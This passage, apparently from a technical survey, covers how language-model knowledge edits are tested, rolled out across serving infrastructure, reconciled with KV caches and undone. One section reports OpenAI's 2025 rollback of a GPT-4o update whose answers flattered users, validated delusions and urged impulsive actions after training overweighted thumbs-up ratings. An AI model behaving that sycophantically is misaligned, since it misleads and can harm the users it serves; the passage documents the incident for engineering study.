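Giving both versions the same prompts removes that variation, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it as the general practice. Only answers that change between right and wrong then matter. Suppose 2% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, a net fall of one point. The formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives

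$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.03-0.01^2)}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}350$$

The operator would expect about 47 answers to get worse and 23 or 24 to get better.

The 3% figure is optimistic. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same Llama 3.1 8B twice, and rounding errors changed 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong. Moving it to other hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. The operator should therefore test both versions on the same hardware and serving software. If 10% of answers changed, the test would need about 7,800 prompts.

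The prompts must also be independent, because ten rewordings of each of 235 questions provide less evidence than 2,350 separate questions. When Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard that the data could not separate rose from four out of nine to six.

Kübler and colleagues reduced the number of test questions by running the original model ten times with some randomness and dropping the questions whose result never changed. The remaining questions, just over half of the original 12,032, included 86% to 89% of those whose results later changed in two compressed versions of the model. But an edit can change answers that randomness doesn't, so the near neighbours should stay in the test.

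### A correction wanted within minutes

Llama 3.1 8B took 5.64 seconds to write 256 tokens in the tests of RILKE. At that speed, 2,350 answers take 3.7 hours one after another, or about three and a half minutes if the operator's machines can write 64 at once. A person or program must then grade the answers. To detect a one-point fall in mathematics, in earlier edits and in refusals, the operator needs a separate sample of similar size for each.

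With 200 shared prompts and 3% of answers changing, the smallest fall that the test would detect four times in five is 3.4 points, so a result of "no significant difference" does little to rule out a smaller fall. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) notes the same problem with its own 150-question comparisons, which could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points.

Operators will often release an urgent weight edit after a small test, while a larger test is still running, and keep the old weights ready to restore. A quick test is more informative when the correction is stored in a side memory instead. The operator can run only the memory lookup on thousands of logged questions and read the few that match, because the unchanged model will answer the rest.

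### How small losses pass one by one

Suppose each edit lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. With 2,350 shared prompts and 3% of answers changing, the test would flag such an edit as harmful only about one time in 20. After 20 edits, accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 78%, quite possibly without the test flagging any of them. Detecting each loss of 0.1 points would take about 235,000 prompts.

Medical statisticians use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline in quality over a series of approved changes. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated companies that keep updating an approved diagnostic program. One simple policy compares each update with the version now in use and allows it to be slightly worse on some measures, so the permitted losses can add up. Another compares every update with the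 first approved version. This limits how far quality can fall below that version, but a later update could lose all the improvements made since then and still pass. In the simulations, quality regularly declined under policies like these, which don't limit the rate of bad approvals.

The policies that worked better compared each candidate with the earlier approved versions, limited the expected rate of bad approvals, and used only newly collected data. For a language model, the old versions must answer the new prompts too, so the operator must keep their weights. The coding tool Cursor also regularly tests models that it updates from their own use before releasing them. Such testing catches slow decline only if some of the comparisons include versions older than the last one.

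## Releasing a new version into a running service

After a correction passes its tests, the operator publishes it by switching the running service to the new version. At that moment, the service holds several copies of the model, half-written answers, and the KV caches of conversations that may have gone on for hours.

### What can become inconsistent

*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's inference engine, which serves about 100 models and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. Copies of the same model run in several clusters and at several sites. For each request, a load balancer picks a copy, partly by which ones already hold a cache of the same opening text. The caches are spread over graphics memory, ordinary memory and remote storage. In three of Alibaba's applications, cache hit rates reached 80–90%. If a rate of 80% means that the service reuses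 four out of five prompt tokens, clearing every cache would make it process five times as much prompt text until the caches filled again.

If the operator publishes the correction about Merz one copy at a time, the copies will give different answers for a while. When half of them have the new weights, a user who asks the same question twice and reaches a random copy each time has a 50% chance of getting both answers. The operator needs to check every copy, because a single check may reach an updated one while others still have the old weights.

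A single answer can also mix two versions. The model may name Scholz as Chancellor at the start of a paragraph using the old weights, then finish the paragraph with the new ones. This can also happen when a service uses separate workers to read the prompt and write the answer, if only one of them has the update. In *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving system, NVIDIA instructs users to load each adapter on both kinds of worker.

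Finally, an update can make a conversation inconsistent. A user who read "Olaf Scholz" before the update may later ask which party he belongs to. The earlier answer is still in the prompt, so the updated model may repeat the error or switch to Merz without explanation. Changing the weights or the cache doesn't remove that text, but the service could add a note that the earlier answer was out of date.

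### What to do with unfinished answers

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, has three modes for handling unfinished answers while its weights change, which vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes. In "wait" mode, the server finishes the running answers with the old weights. In "abort" mode, it stops them and returns what it has written so far. In "keep" mode, it freezes them and continues with the new weights. The developers built these modes for training, but an operator who publishes a correction faces the same choice.

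If a server waits for its running answers to finish before it updates, each answer comes from a single version of the model. However, the server rejects new requests while it waits and updates, and a long reasoning answer can take minutes. An operator with many copies of the model can avoid an outage by updating a few at a time. For example, if the operator updates 20 copies in pairs and each pair takes three minutes, the service keeps 90% of its capacity, but its copies run different versions for up to half an hour.

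Stopping the answers is faster but wastes work. At the speed measured in the tests of RILKE, stopping an answer after 1,000 tokens wastes about 22 seconds of generation. Restarting the whole server is worse. *PipeLive* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the downtime at minutes, because the server has to reload its weights and rebuild its caches. The server also loses all the requests in progress.

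The operator can also pin each conversation to the version it started with. This avoids contradictions within a conversation, but a user with a long conversation keeps getting the wrong answer, and the service has to keep the old version in memory. For Llama 3 8B, a second full set of weights takes another 16 GB. Session affinity in NVIDIA's Dynamo keeps sending a conversation to the same worker, but it doesn't pin the version, since the worker's weights can still change.

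| Policy | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finish on the old version | One version in each answer | The old version stays in use for minutes, and each copy rejects new requests while it finishes |
| Stop and start again | One version, after a delay | The service repeats work |
| Pin the conversation | One version in each conversation | The old version stays in memory, and long conversations keep the error |
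| Switch in mid-answer | Sometimes two versions in one answer | Mixed text and a stale cache |

If the edit corrects the name of the German Chancellor, answers already in progress can finish on the old version, because naming Scholz for a few more minutes does little harm. If the model is stating a dangerous dose of a medicine, the operator should stop the answers in progress.

vLLM can also record which version wrote which part of an answer. The operator gives each version a label, and the server returns the range of output tokens that each one produced, so a log can show that tokens 0 to 119 came from "v7" and the rest from "v8". vLLM doesn't check these labels, and an operator can change one without changing the weights. Asking each copy who the Chancellor is remains the better test.

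### Getting new weights to every copy

The simplest way to update a copy is to load the whole model again, which takes 30 to more than 100 seconds according to vLLM (2025). Sending the weights directly from one set of graphics processors to another is much faster. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of Kimi K2, about 2 TB, to four copies in 7.53 seconds, using 48 machines with eight H100 processors each.

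A large model is split over many processors, and in the usual broadcast each one receives the whole model and keeps only its own part. Hao and colleagues made their main saving by having each processor request only the part it needs. They also overlapped collecting, sending and loading the weights. On a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, these changes cut the time from 64.7 to 3.5 seconds.

It also helps when a copy fails. A broadcast can fail completely if one receiver fails, but here the remaining copies kept running and the failed one received the current weights at the next update. In training, that update comes soon, but if corrections are days apart, a copy that crashes and reloads the original weights from disk will name Scholz again until someone notices. The operator should make every copy fetch the current version before it takes requests.

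The operator can also send only the weights that have changed. Training systems do this because servers usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with coarse steps. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step that moves a weight by 0.000001 usually leaves the stored value unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) sends 140 MB per update instead of 14 GB in this way, with no loss of information. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise sends the position and new value of each changed weight, and the receiver rebuilds the new weights bit for bit.

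Rounding the edited weights to BF16 can weaken a correction. If the edit spreads small changes over a whole matrix, rounding may erase some of them. The release test should therefore use the rounded weights that the service will run.

*AReaL-DTE* (2026) compares systems that send the new value of each changed weight with systems that send the difference to add to it. New values are safer if a network error makes a server apply the same message twice, because adding a difference again doubles the correction. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all produce differences, so the operator should convert them to new values before sending them, or make sure that each copy of the model applies them exactly once.

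vLLM's current documentation, *Weight Transfer*, also warns that if an update fails partway, the model stays partly reloaded while the server still reports that it is healthy. A load balancer that relies on this report would keep sending users to a broken model. The operator has to repeat the complete update before the server generates anything. The web commands for these updates work only in the server's development mode, which suggests that the developers intended them for training rather than for a public service.

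A side memory is easier to distribute. For a model of this size, a GRACE correction is two vectors totaling about 16 KB. GRACE changes a layer's output only at the last token of the prompt, so cached text before that token stays valid.

### Adapters as versions

A LoRA adapter is also small enough to load while the server runs. In Dynamo, the operator sends each worker the adapter's name and location. On Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, a controller can do this for all the workers and show how many are ready. vLLM can also load adapters at run time, but according to its documentation, this is risky in production because users may be able to manage adapters too. The operator should allow these commands only from a private network.

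The server can process requests for different adapters, and for the original model, in the same batch. All the requests share the large frozen matrix $W_0$, and only the small adapter term $BAx$ differs. Pinning therefore takes little extra memory, even though the old and new versions run side by side. New conversations use the new adapter, existing ones keep the old one, and the operator unloads the old adapter once no conversation uses it.

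Some weight edits can take this form too. ROME's update is a column multiplied by a row, which is an adapter of rank 1. Storing it for one matrix in Llama 3 8B takes 18,432 numbers instead of 58.7 million. A MEMIT batch of 50 facts gives an update of rank at most 50 in each edited layer, within the limit of 64 that NVIDIA uses in its examples. Because the server computes an adapter's correction separately, small changes also don't disappear when the server rounds $W_0$.

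Dynamo uses adapter names to match cached text to adapters, so if the operator replaces an adapter but keeps its name, Dynamo will treat caches from the old version as valid. vLLM can replace an adapter in place under the same identification number, and it doesn't enforce unique numbers. Its cache labels don't cover the base weights either, so its documentation recommends clearing the cache after an update or adding a different "salt", an extra piece of text in the label, for each version. Giving every release a new name, such as "corrections-v8", avoids confusion between adapter versions.

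Another design keeps old caches valid. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) adds support for Activated LoRA to vLLM. An Activated LoRA adapter affects only the tokens after the point where the server switches it on, so the adapted model can reuse the original model's cache of the earlier tokens.

### Changing the weights in mid-answer

Reinforcement learning provides the most evidence on switching versions mid-answer. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. If the servers finish every answer before each update, most of their processors end up idle until the longest answers are done.

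*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) avoids that wait. Its servers check for new weights between tokens. When the trainer has some ready, the servers pause briefly to receive them, then continue each unfinished answer with the new weights and the old KV cache. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, trained this way on mathematics problems, reached the same scores about twice as fast as when it alternated between writing answers and training on them.

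They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of these mixed answers from the newest model, changing the weights about every 64 tokens and using up to 32 versions in one answer. The mixed answers were much closer to the newest model than answers written entirely by an old version. Keeping the old cache gave only a slightly higher divergence than recomputing it.

Later systems have adopted this approach with some variations:

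- *Olmo 3* (2025) changes the weights without pausing the server or clearing its cache. This raised throughput up to four times compared with finishing all answers first, with no loss of accuracy.
- *INTELLECT-3* (2025) interrupts generation while the weights arrive, and one long answer can span several versions.
- *Motif 3* (2026) pauses all its servers at a common point and keeps their requests and caches. It labels each output with a version and discards any that are more than one training step old.
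- *Miles v0.1* (2026) updates servers that run SGLang, another widely used inference server, after each training step.

These results show that changing the weights in mid-answer is routine. They are weaker evidence that it is safe when correcting errors, because each training step changes the model very little, while an edit is meant to change one answer completely. In an answer of 200 tokens, the average divergence could stay low even if the one token that matters is wrong, such as "Scholz" instead of "Merz". A training system can also give less weight to tokens that the new version would be unlikely to write, but a user reads the whole answer, including the part the old version wrote.

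*Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces some layers with compressed copies in mid-answer when a server is overloaded. Each swap takes about 6 milliseconds per layer, and the system keeps the cache. A compressed layer is meant to behave like the original, so the old cache remains nearly right. After a correction, however, the cache may hold the error that the operator wants to remove.

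### Old caches under new weights

An edit makes only part of the cache stale. If it changes the feed-forward part of layer 10, the cached keys and values up to and including that layer stay valid, because the model computes them before it reaches the change. Those in later layers may all be stale. If the edit changes how layer 10 computes its keys or values, that layer's cache is stale too. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, LocFT-BF's fine-tuning edit to layer 22 therefore leaves about two-thirds of the cache valid, whereas an edit to an early layer makes nearly all of it stale.

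A stale cache can prevent a ROME edit from having any effect. The edit acts when the model processes the last token of "Chancellor of Germany". If the user wrote those words before the update, the cache holds the result computed with the old weights. When the user then asks "Which party does he belong to?", the new weights never process that phrase. The edit would take effect if the new question named the Chancellor's office again.

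In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on Qwen2.5 7B by updating an adapter up to 32 times while keeping the cache of a text of about 16,000 tokens. After four updates, the KL divergence between the answers with the old cache and with a fresh one was below 0.007. After 32, it was 3.8 on one set of questions and 5.4 on another. On the first set, the updates raised the score from 7.1% to 16.4% with a fresh cache, but with the old cache the score was 7.0%.

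This is consistent with PipelineRL, where the updates were tiny and much of each answer's cache was recent. The harm depends on how large the changes are, which part of the model they affect and how much the answer relies on old text. None of these studies tested edits to single facts.

### How much of the cache to recompute

Recomputing every affected layer is exact but slow for a long conversation. Cao and colleagues asked when a server could stop earlier. Suppose it has refreshed the cache in all layers before layer $b$ and left the rest old. Let $z^{(b)}$ be the resulting logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Refreshing one more layer changes them to $z^{(b+1)}$. With $N$ layers in total, the influence of the part that is still old is

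$$T_b = \sum_{\ell=b}^{N-1}\left\|z^{(\ell)}-z^{(\ell+1)}\right\|$$

These steps lead from the present logits to those of a fully fresh cache, so the distance between the two can't exceed $T_b$. The KL divergence grows at most with the square of that distance. The function behind it, log-sum-exp, has a curvature of at most 1/2, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*\,\|\,p^{(b)}\right)\le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,T_b^2=\frac{T_b^2}{4}$$

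where $p^*$ are the next-token probabilities with a fresh cache and $p^{(b)}$ those with the partly old one. To keep the divergence within 0.05, it is enough that $T_b$ is at most $2\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.45.

Even when the divergence is small, the model is guaranteed to choose the same word only if $T_b$ is less than half the gap between the two highest logits. For example, if a fresh cache would put "Merz" 0.6 ahead of "Scholz", $T_b$ must be below 0.3. An old cache can therefore most easily undo a correction that only just succeeds.

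The server can't use this guarantee while it runs, because computing $T_b$ requires the fresh cache that the server is meant to avoid computing. CacheReforge uses an estimate instead. It marks each layer of the cache with the version of the adapter that produced it. After an update, it measures how far the adapter's weights have moved since that version and multiplies the distance by the layer's previously measured sensitivity. If the result reaches 1 for any layer, the server recomputes the cache from the first affected layer through the last one that reached 1, and updates the marks on those layers only. To restart partway up the model, it must also store the vectors that entered the first of these layers, in addition to the ordinary cache.

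Cao and colleagues tested this with 32 updates in a row to a middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Mean KL divergence | Same first token as with a fresh cache | Layers recomputed | Time spent on the cache over 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50.3 s |
| Recompute all affected layers | 0 | 100% | 50% | 28.8 s |
| CacheReforge | 0.034 | 94.0% | 5.4% | 3.4 s |
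| Keep the old cache | 0.439 | 84.5% | 0% | 0.3 s |

CacheReforge cut the mean divergence by 92.4% compared with keeping the old cache, while recomputing 5.44% of the layers. It reused the cache unchanged after about 27 of the 32 updates. Choosing when to recompute and which layers to recompute matters, since recomputing the same two layers after every update took more computation and left a divergence of 0.22.

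For a correction, the 94.0% is the most worrying figure, because in the other 6% of cases the first token still differed from what the updated model would have written, and the changed fact could easily be among them. The sensitivities also come from particular models, tasks and kinds of update, so they may not apply to an edit about the Chancellor.

Recomputing more layers doesn't always help either. In 50 of 72 tests on a smaller model, the divergence increased at some point as more layers were recomputed, because errors in different layers had been cancelling out. The old cache was good enough in 37 of the 72 tests, recomputing some of the affected layers was enough in 18, and the other 17 needed all of them. An operator could use CacheReforge for most conversations and recompute all affected layers in those that mention the corrected subject.

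### Rebuilding the cache exactly

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, avoid the estimate by restricting the update to the model's last block, or layer. Everything below it stays frozen, so the vector $u_t$ that enters the last block's attention for token $t$ is the same in every version. The only stale part of the cache is the last block's keys and values. With an adapter, the key is

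$$k_t = R_t\left(W_Ku_t + b_K + s_KB_KA_Ku_t\right)$$

where $b_K$ is a fixed offset, $s_K$ a fixed scale, and $R_t$ a rotation that encodes the token's position. LiveLoRA keeps $A_K$ fixed and lets only $B_K$ change between versions. When the model first reads a token, the server saves $W_Ku_t+b_K$ and the short vector $A_Ku_t$, the token's coordinates, which has 32 numbers in the main tests. After an update, it puts the new $B_K$ into the formula and gets the new key without reading the text again. Values work the same way, without the rotation. The server then runs the latest token through the last block again to get new logits.

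In exact arithmetic, the result is the same as reprocessing the whole conversation with the new adapter. Real hardware rounds numbers, so small differences remain, but they never changed the most likely token in the tests of growing conversations.

The server prepares the new cache and logits without touching those in use. It then takes a lock, which briefly blocks other operations, and checks that no conversation has advanced in the meantime. If none has, it publishes the adapter, cache and logits together; otherwise it rejects the update. A failure before publication leaves the old version in place, so no conversation runs on a mixture of old and new parts.

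For a conversation of 32,700 tokens on Qwen2.5 3B, this took 18 milliseconds, compared with 919 for processing the text again. For 32 conversations of 8,192 tokens each, it took 66 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds.

Ordinary answers are about 4.8% slower than with the plain model when the coordinates are saved, though most of the slowdown comes from safety checks that the other methods in the comparison also used. Huang and colleagues estimate that at a length of about 8,000 tokens, LiveLoRA uses less computation overall only if updates come more often than about once every 600 tokens. An operator who publishes a few corrections a day would use more computation in total but have a shorter pause at each release. A simpler method, which stores the vectors that enter the last block and runs that block again, took about 15 milliseconds per update, compared with 10 for LiveLoRA. It used almost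 the same amount of computation in total but needed 3.4 times as much extra storage.

Nobody has yet shown that LiveLoRA can make useful corrections. Huang and colleagues tested it with random changes to the adapter, which can measure speed and exactness but not how well such an adapter learns. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning tests showed that the choice of layer matters. The last block is a poor place to store a fact that other answers depend on, because no later layer can use "Merz" to look up his party before the model writes the next token. Changing an earlier block means rerunning all the blocks above it over the whole conversation, and Huang and colleagues did not measure that overhead.

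### What large services would still need

LiveLoRA ran in one process on one GPU, and its lock covers only that process. A service with copies of the model at several sites would need to switch them all together, or at least keep each conversation on one version while the copies switch one by one. It would also need a way to handle a site losing its connection during the switch. None of the studies here measures how long a correction takes to reach every copy and every open conversation of a large service.

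Shared caches add another difficulty. In RTP-LLM, many conversations can reuse the same stored text, and workers can load it from remote storage. Each piece of the cache would have to carry CacheReforge's version marks, and during a gradual release, two workers might need different cached versions of the same text. Cao and colleagues tested models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, but did not test a cache shared by copies running different versions.

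Alibaba's experience with frequent releases in general is encouraging. A new version of RTP-LLM first receives a small part of the traffic, while engineers compare its errors, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the version in service. If it does worse, they stop the release and can return to the previous version. The share of failed requests in one cluster fell over about 80 days of such updates, and later in that period it was below 0.01% on nearly all days.

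But those releases changed the serving software, and the checks test for technical faults. A fluent answer that still names Scholz as Chancellor would pass all of them. An operator who releases corrections this way should also ask every copy the questions whose answers were edited, and some similar ones, as it joins the new version.

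## Undoing an edit

A correction can pass every test and still turn out to be wrong. Suppose a model rightly names Friedrich Merz as Chancellor, and the operator, misled by a false report that he has resigned, edits it to name a successor. How hard this is to undo depends on what the operator has kept. If the operator saved the previous weights, they can restore the earlier version. But if a thousand good corrections have followed the bad one, restoring those weights would erase them all, so the operator has to remove only the bad edit. Someone who received the model after it was edited may have neither the original weights nor a log of the changes.

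### Restoring a whole version

In April 2025, OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, by restoring a whole earlier version. The update, released on 25 April, had made the model's answers noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints about uncritical praise for almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans.

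OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after the faulty version had run for three days. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the earlier version again and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today". For part of that day, free and paying users therefore had different versions. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes Altman's message and puts the number of active users at 500 million.

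Flattery affects answers on every subject, so OpenAI couldn't fix it by editing the answer to a single question. Rolling back a whole version also doesn't require a diagnosis first. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. OpenAI published its detailed account only on 2 May, after users had the earlier version back. Willison (2025) compared that account to a good report on a service outage and noted its disclosure that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since launch.

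Restoring an earlier version of the weights also undoes every other change made since that version. An operator who publishes corrections every day and returns to last week's weights will bring back the errors corrected during that week.

The operator should restore the saved weights rather than subtract the update, because rounding can erase the original values. Suppose an edit adds 0.02 to a weight of 0.00005. In BF16, the server rounds both the edit and the new weight to 0.02002, so subtracting one from the other gives zero instead of 0.00005. Like publishing any other version, a rollback leaves stale caches, which can carry the wrong answer into the restored version.

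### Why one edit is hard to subtract

Suppose the operator has saved the change that each edit made. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix, $D_1$ the edit about the false resignation, and $D_2$ a later edit to another fact, with key $k_2$ and value $v_2$. The editing method calculated $D_2$ with $D_1$ already in place, so

$$(W_0 + D_1 + D_2)\,k_2 = v_2$$

Subtracting $D_1$ leaves

$$(W_0 + D_2)\,k_2 = v_2 - D_1k_2$$

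The later correction now misses its value by $D_1k_2$, and it stays exact only if that product is zero. For ROME, the product is

$$D_1k_2 = r_1\,\frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1}$$

where $r_1$ is the error that the first edit corrected. If the two keys barely overlap, the model will probably still give the corrected answer. The loss is greatest when both facts concern the same subject, such as the Chancellor's name and salary. ROME then gives them nearly equal keys, and the subtraction removes almost the whole of $r_1$ from the later value.

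Subtracting an edit can go wrong, as the small layer that illustrated ROME shows. The edit about the Chancellor sent $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, but it also moved $(0,1)$, which could be the key for a small-town mayor, to $(0.8,\,0.2)$. Suppose a user complains about the mayor, and the operator makes a second edit that restores the mayor's output to $(0,1)$ by adding $(-0.8,\,0.8)$. If the operator then subtracts the first edit, the second edit's correction remains, and the layer maps the mayor's key to $(-0.8,\,1.8)$. It maps the Chancellor's key to $(0.2,\,1.8)$ instead of the original $(1,1)$, because the second edit changed that output too.

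Subtracting the most recent edit is always safe, apart from rounding error, because no later edit depends on it. Methods such as MEMIT change several layers, so removing an older edit also alters the keys that reach the higher layers. A product of zero in each layer would therefore still not guarantee a clean removal.

### Replaying the log

The dependable way to undo an edit is to restore the base weights and reapply every edit in the log except the bad one. Yang and colleagues measured about ten seconds per edit for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, so replaying the other 999 edits in a log of 1,000 would take nearly three hours. RLEdit would need about ten minutes, and UltraEdit just over one. If the bad edit is recent, the operator can start from a copy of the weights saved shortly before it. One edited matrix of Llama 3 8B takes up 117 MB at 16 bits per weight, so saving a copy of it after every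 50 edits would take about 2.3 GB per 1,000 edits.

A replay produces new weights, so the operator must rerun the release test, including the questions from every remaining correction. Until the replayed version is ready, the operator can state in the system prompt that Merz is still Chancellor.

The recursive least-squares method offers a shortcut, because its matrix $A$ keeps a running record of the keys of all the edits. If the operator has also stored the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ of the bad edit, the matrix without it is

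$$W' = W - (v_j - Wk_j)\,k_j^\top\left(A - k_jk_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

In exact arithmetic, this shortcut gives the same result as a fresh fit to the remaining keys and values, regardless of the order of the edits. The keys stay fixed if every edit changes the same matrix in one layer. But the editing method chose the later values while the bad edit was in place, and replaying the edits without it might produce slightly different ones. The shortcut therefore needs the same tests as a replay.

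### OneEdit's record of facts

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, describe a system that removes an old correction before writing a new one about the same fact. A small language model turns a user's sentence into a triple. The system then looks for the triple in a knowledge graph, a database of such facts, and follows one of three rules:

- If the graph already contains the triple, the system leaves the model alone.
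- If the graph has the same subject and relation with a different object, the system subtracts the stored change for the old object, makes the new edit and updates the graph.
- If the graph has neither, the system adds the triple and makes the edit.

The system removes the old edit first because repeated edits to one fact with ROME, MEMIT or fine-tuning leave traces of earlier answers in the weights. The graph also handles relations that work in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, an edit changes Ivana Trump's husband to Ricardo Mazzuchelli. The system finds that this conflicts with the stored marriage to Donald Trump, withdraws the outdated fact and updates the relation in both directions.

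Zhang and colleagues tested OneEdit, which removes the old edit before making a new one, by having two or three simulated users change the same fact to different answers. With three users on GPT-J, MEMIT's locality was 0.33 on its own and 0.98 inside OneEdit, but its reliability fell from 0.99 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues name faulty extraction of triples and gaps in the graph as OneEdit's main weaknesses. On Qwen2 7B, MEMIT's locality was above 0.99 with or without OneEdit, so removing the old edit first made little difference to unrelated answers.

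The OneEdit paper states that this procedure can "perfectly eliminate any previous edits". For weight edits, that is true only if no other edit has been made in between. The tests didn't check whether corrections to other facts survived a subtraction. When OneEdit uses GRACE, it avoids this problem by deleting the entry.

The reported time savings of 40% and 70% come from comparing one edit in OneEdit with two or three ordinary edits. But OneEdit also has to edit the model for each new answer. It saves time mainly when an earlier answer becomes right again, as when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, because it can add the stored change back to the weights. That change was computed for an earlier state of the weights, so adding it back can disturb other edits, just as subtracting it can.

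### Deleting a key in SoLA

SoLA, the method of Luo and colleagues, avoids subtraction by giving each edit a separate LoRA adapter. The system trains the adapter on one correction, then freezes both the adapter and a key taken from the hidden state at the last token of the question. For each new question, the first edited layer finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, all the edited layers use the matching adapter. Otherwise, they use the original weights. To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key so that the system can no longer select the adapter. The operator can keep the adapter on disk and restore the key if the deletion was a mistake.

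The researchers demonstrated rollback on five ZsRE questions. When asked which constellation contains the star Nu Cancri, the original model answered "Hydra" and the edited model answered "Cancer". Once the key was deleted, the model answered "Hydra" again. Deleting the keys for three other questions also restored the original answers exactly. The researchers kept the key for the fifth question, and the corrected answer remained.

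OneEdit described rollback, both for weight edits and for GRACE, two years before Luo and colleagues presented SoLA as the first reversible editing method in the literature. SoLA's contribution is to combine easy removal with adapters, which can change more of the computation than GRACE's single vector. The main comparison uses BERT, T5 and GPT2-XL, which are small or old. A second comparison covers Llama 3 8B and two other models of similar size, but it measures how well the edits work and doesn't test removing them.

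Five questions are enough to show the simple mechanism, but they don't cover cases where deleting a key may not restore the original answer. If the operator corrected the same question twice, deleting the newer key may expose the older correction. If another key lies close enough to the question, the question may go to the wrong adapter. After each deletion, the operator should ask the question again and check which entry, if any, it now matches.

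### Removing edits without the original weights

An organisation may take over a model that someone else has edited, without a log of the edits or a copy of the original. If the base model is public, the easiest solution is to download it again. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied what is possible when the base model isn't available.

Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

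$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Each part is a column multiplied by a row, with its size given by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and the largest part comes first. A ROME edit is also a column multiplied by a row. If the edit is larger than anything else in the matrix, it will appear almost unchanged as the first part, and deleting that part will remove it. This is nearly what happened in GPT2-XL, where the first part had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20 for the first part and 0.37 for the second, so the edit was spread over several parts.

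Youssef and colleagues made 310 separate ROME edits from CounterFact and deleted up to 15 of the largest parts. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token was the same as before the edit. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Model | Parts deleted | Original token restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
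| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method removes the false answer more often than it restores the original one. In one example, the original Llama 3 gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, an edit changed it to Belgian, and the repaired model gave it as American. Youssef and colleagues describe such answers as semantically close to the originals, but a user would still get a wrong answer.

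Edits by other methods are harder to remove this way. For single MEMIT edits, the best recovery was 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit's changes stand out so little that the best result on Llama 3, 64%, required deleting 2,162 parts of a matrix that has at most 4,096. The researchers found the best number of parts to delete by comparing results with the original model's answers. An operator without the original model would have to guess. Llama 3 did as well on six general tests after a reversal as before it, but those tests covered only ROME edits with 15 parts deleted.

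Deleting the largest parts removes good corrections along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove only chosen edits. They take the largest 512 parts of each edited matrix (256 for GPT2-XL) and multiply every entry of $u_i$ and $v_i$ by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They then rescale each vector to its former length so that the other corrections stored in the same part don't weaken.

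The gates start at 0.9, and gradient descent adjusts them using rephrased questions about the facts to reverse. The original model is unavailable, so the target is the output of a rough substitute, which is the edited model with all the largest parts deleted. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the subject's last token, where ROME-like methods make their edits. The method requires the subject and relation of every fact to reverse, but no information about the other edits.

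Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them at once. They compared the gates with a simpler approach, which uses AlphaEdit to write the substitute model's answers back into the weights. In the table, "reversed" is the share of the 50 facts chosen for reversal for which the next token matched the original model's. "Kept" is the share of the other 50 for which it matched the edited model's. All figures are for Llama 3 8B.

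| Edits and data | Gates: reversed | Gates: kept | Writing back: reversed | Writing back: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 76% | 84% | 76% | 91% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 59% | 55% | 59% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 50% | 57% | 51% | 79% |
| ROME, ZsRE | 73% | 87% | 61% | 86% |
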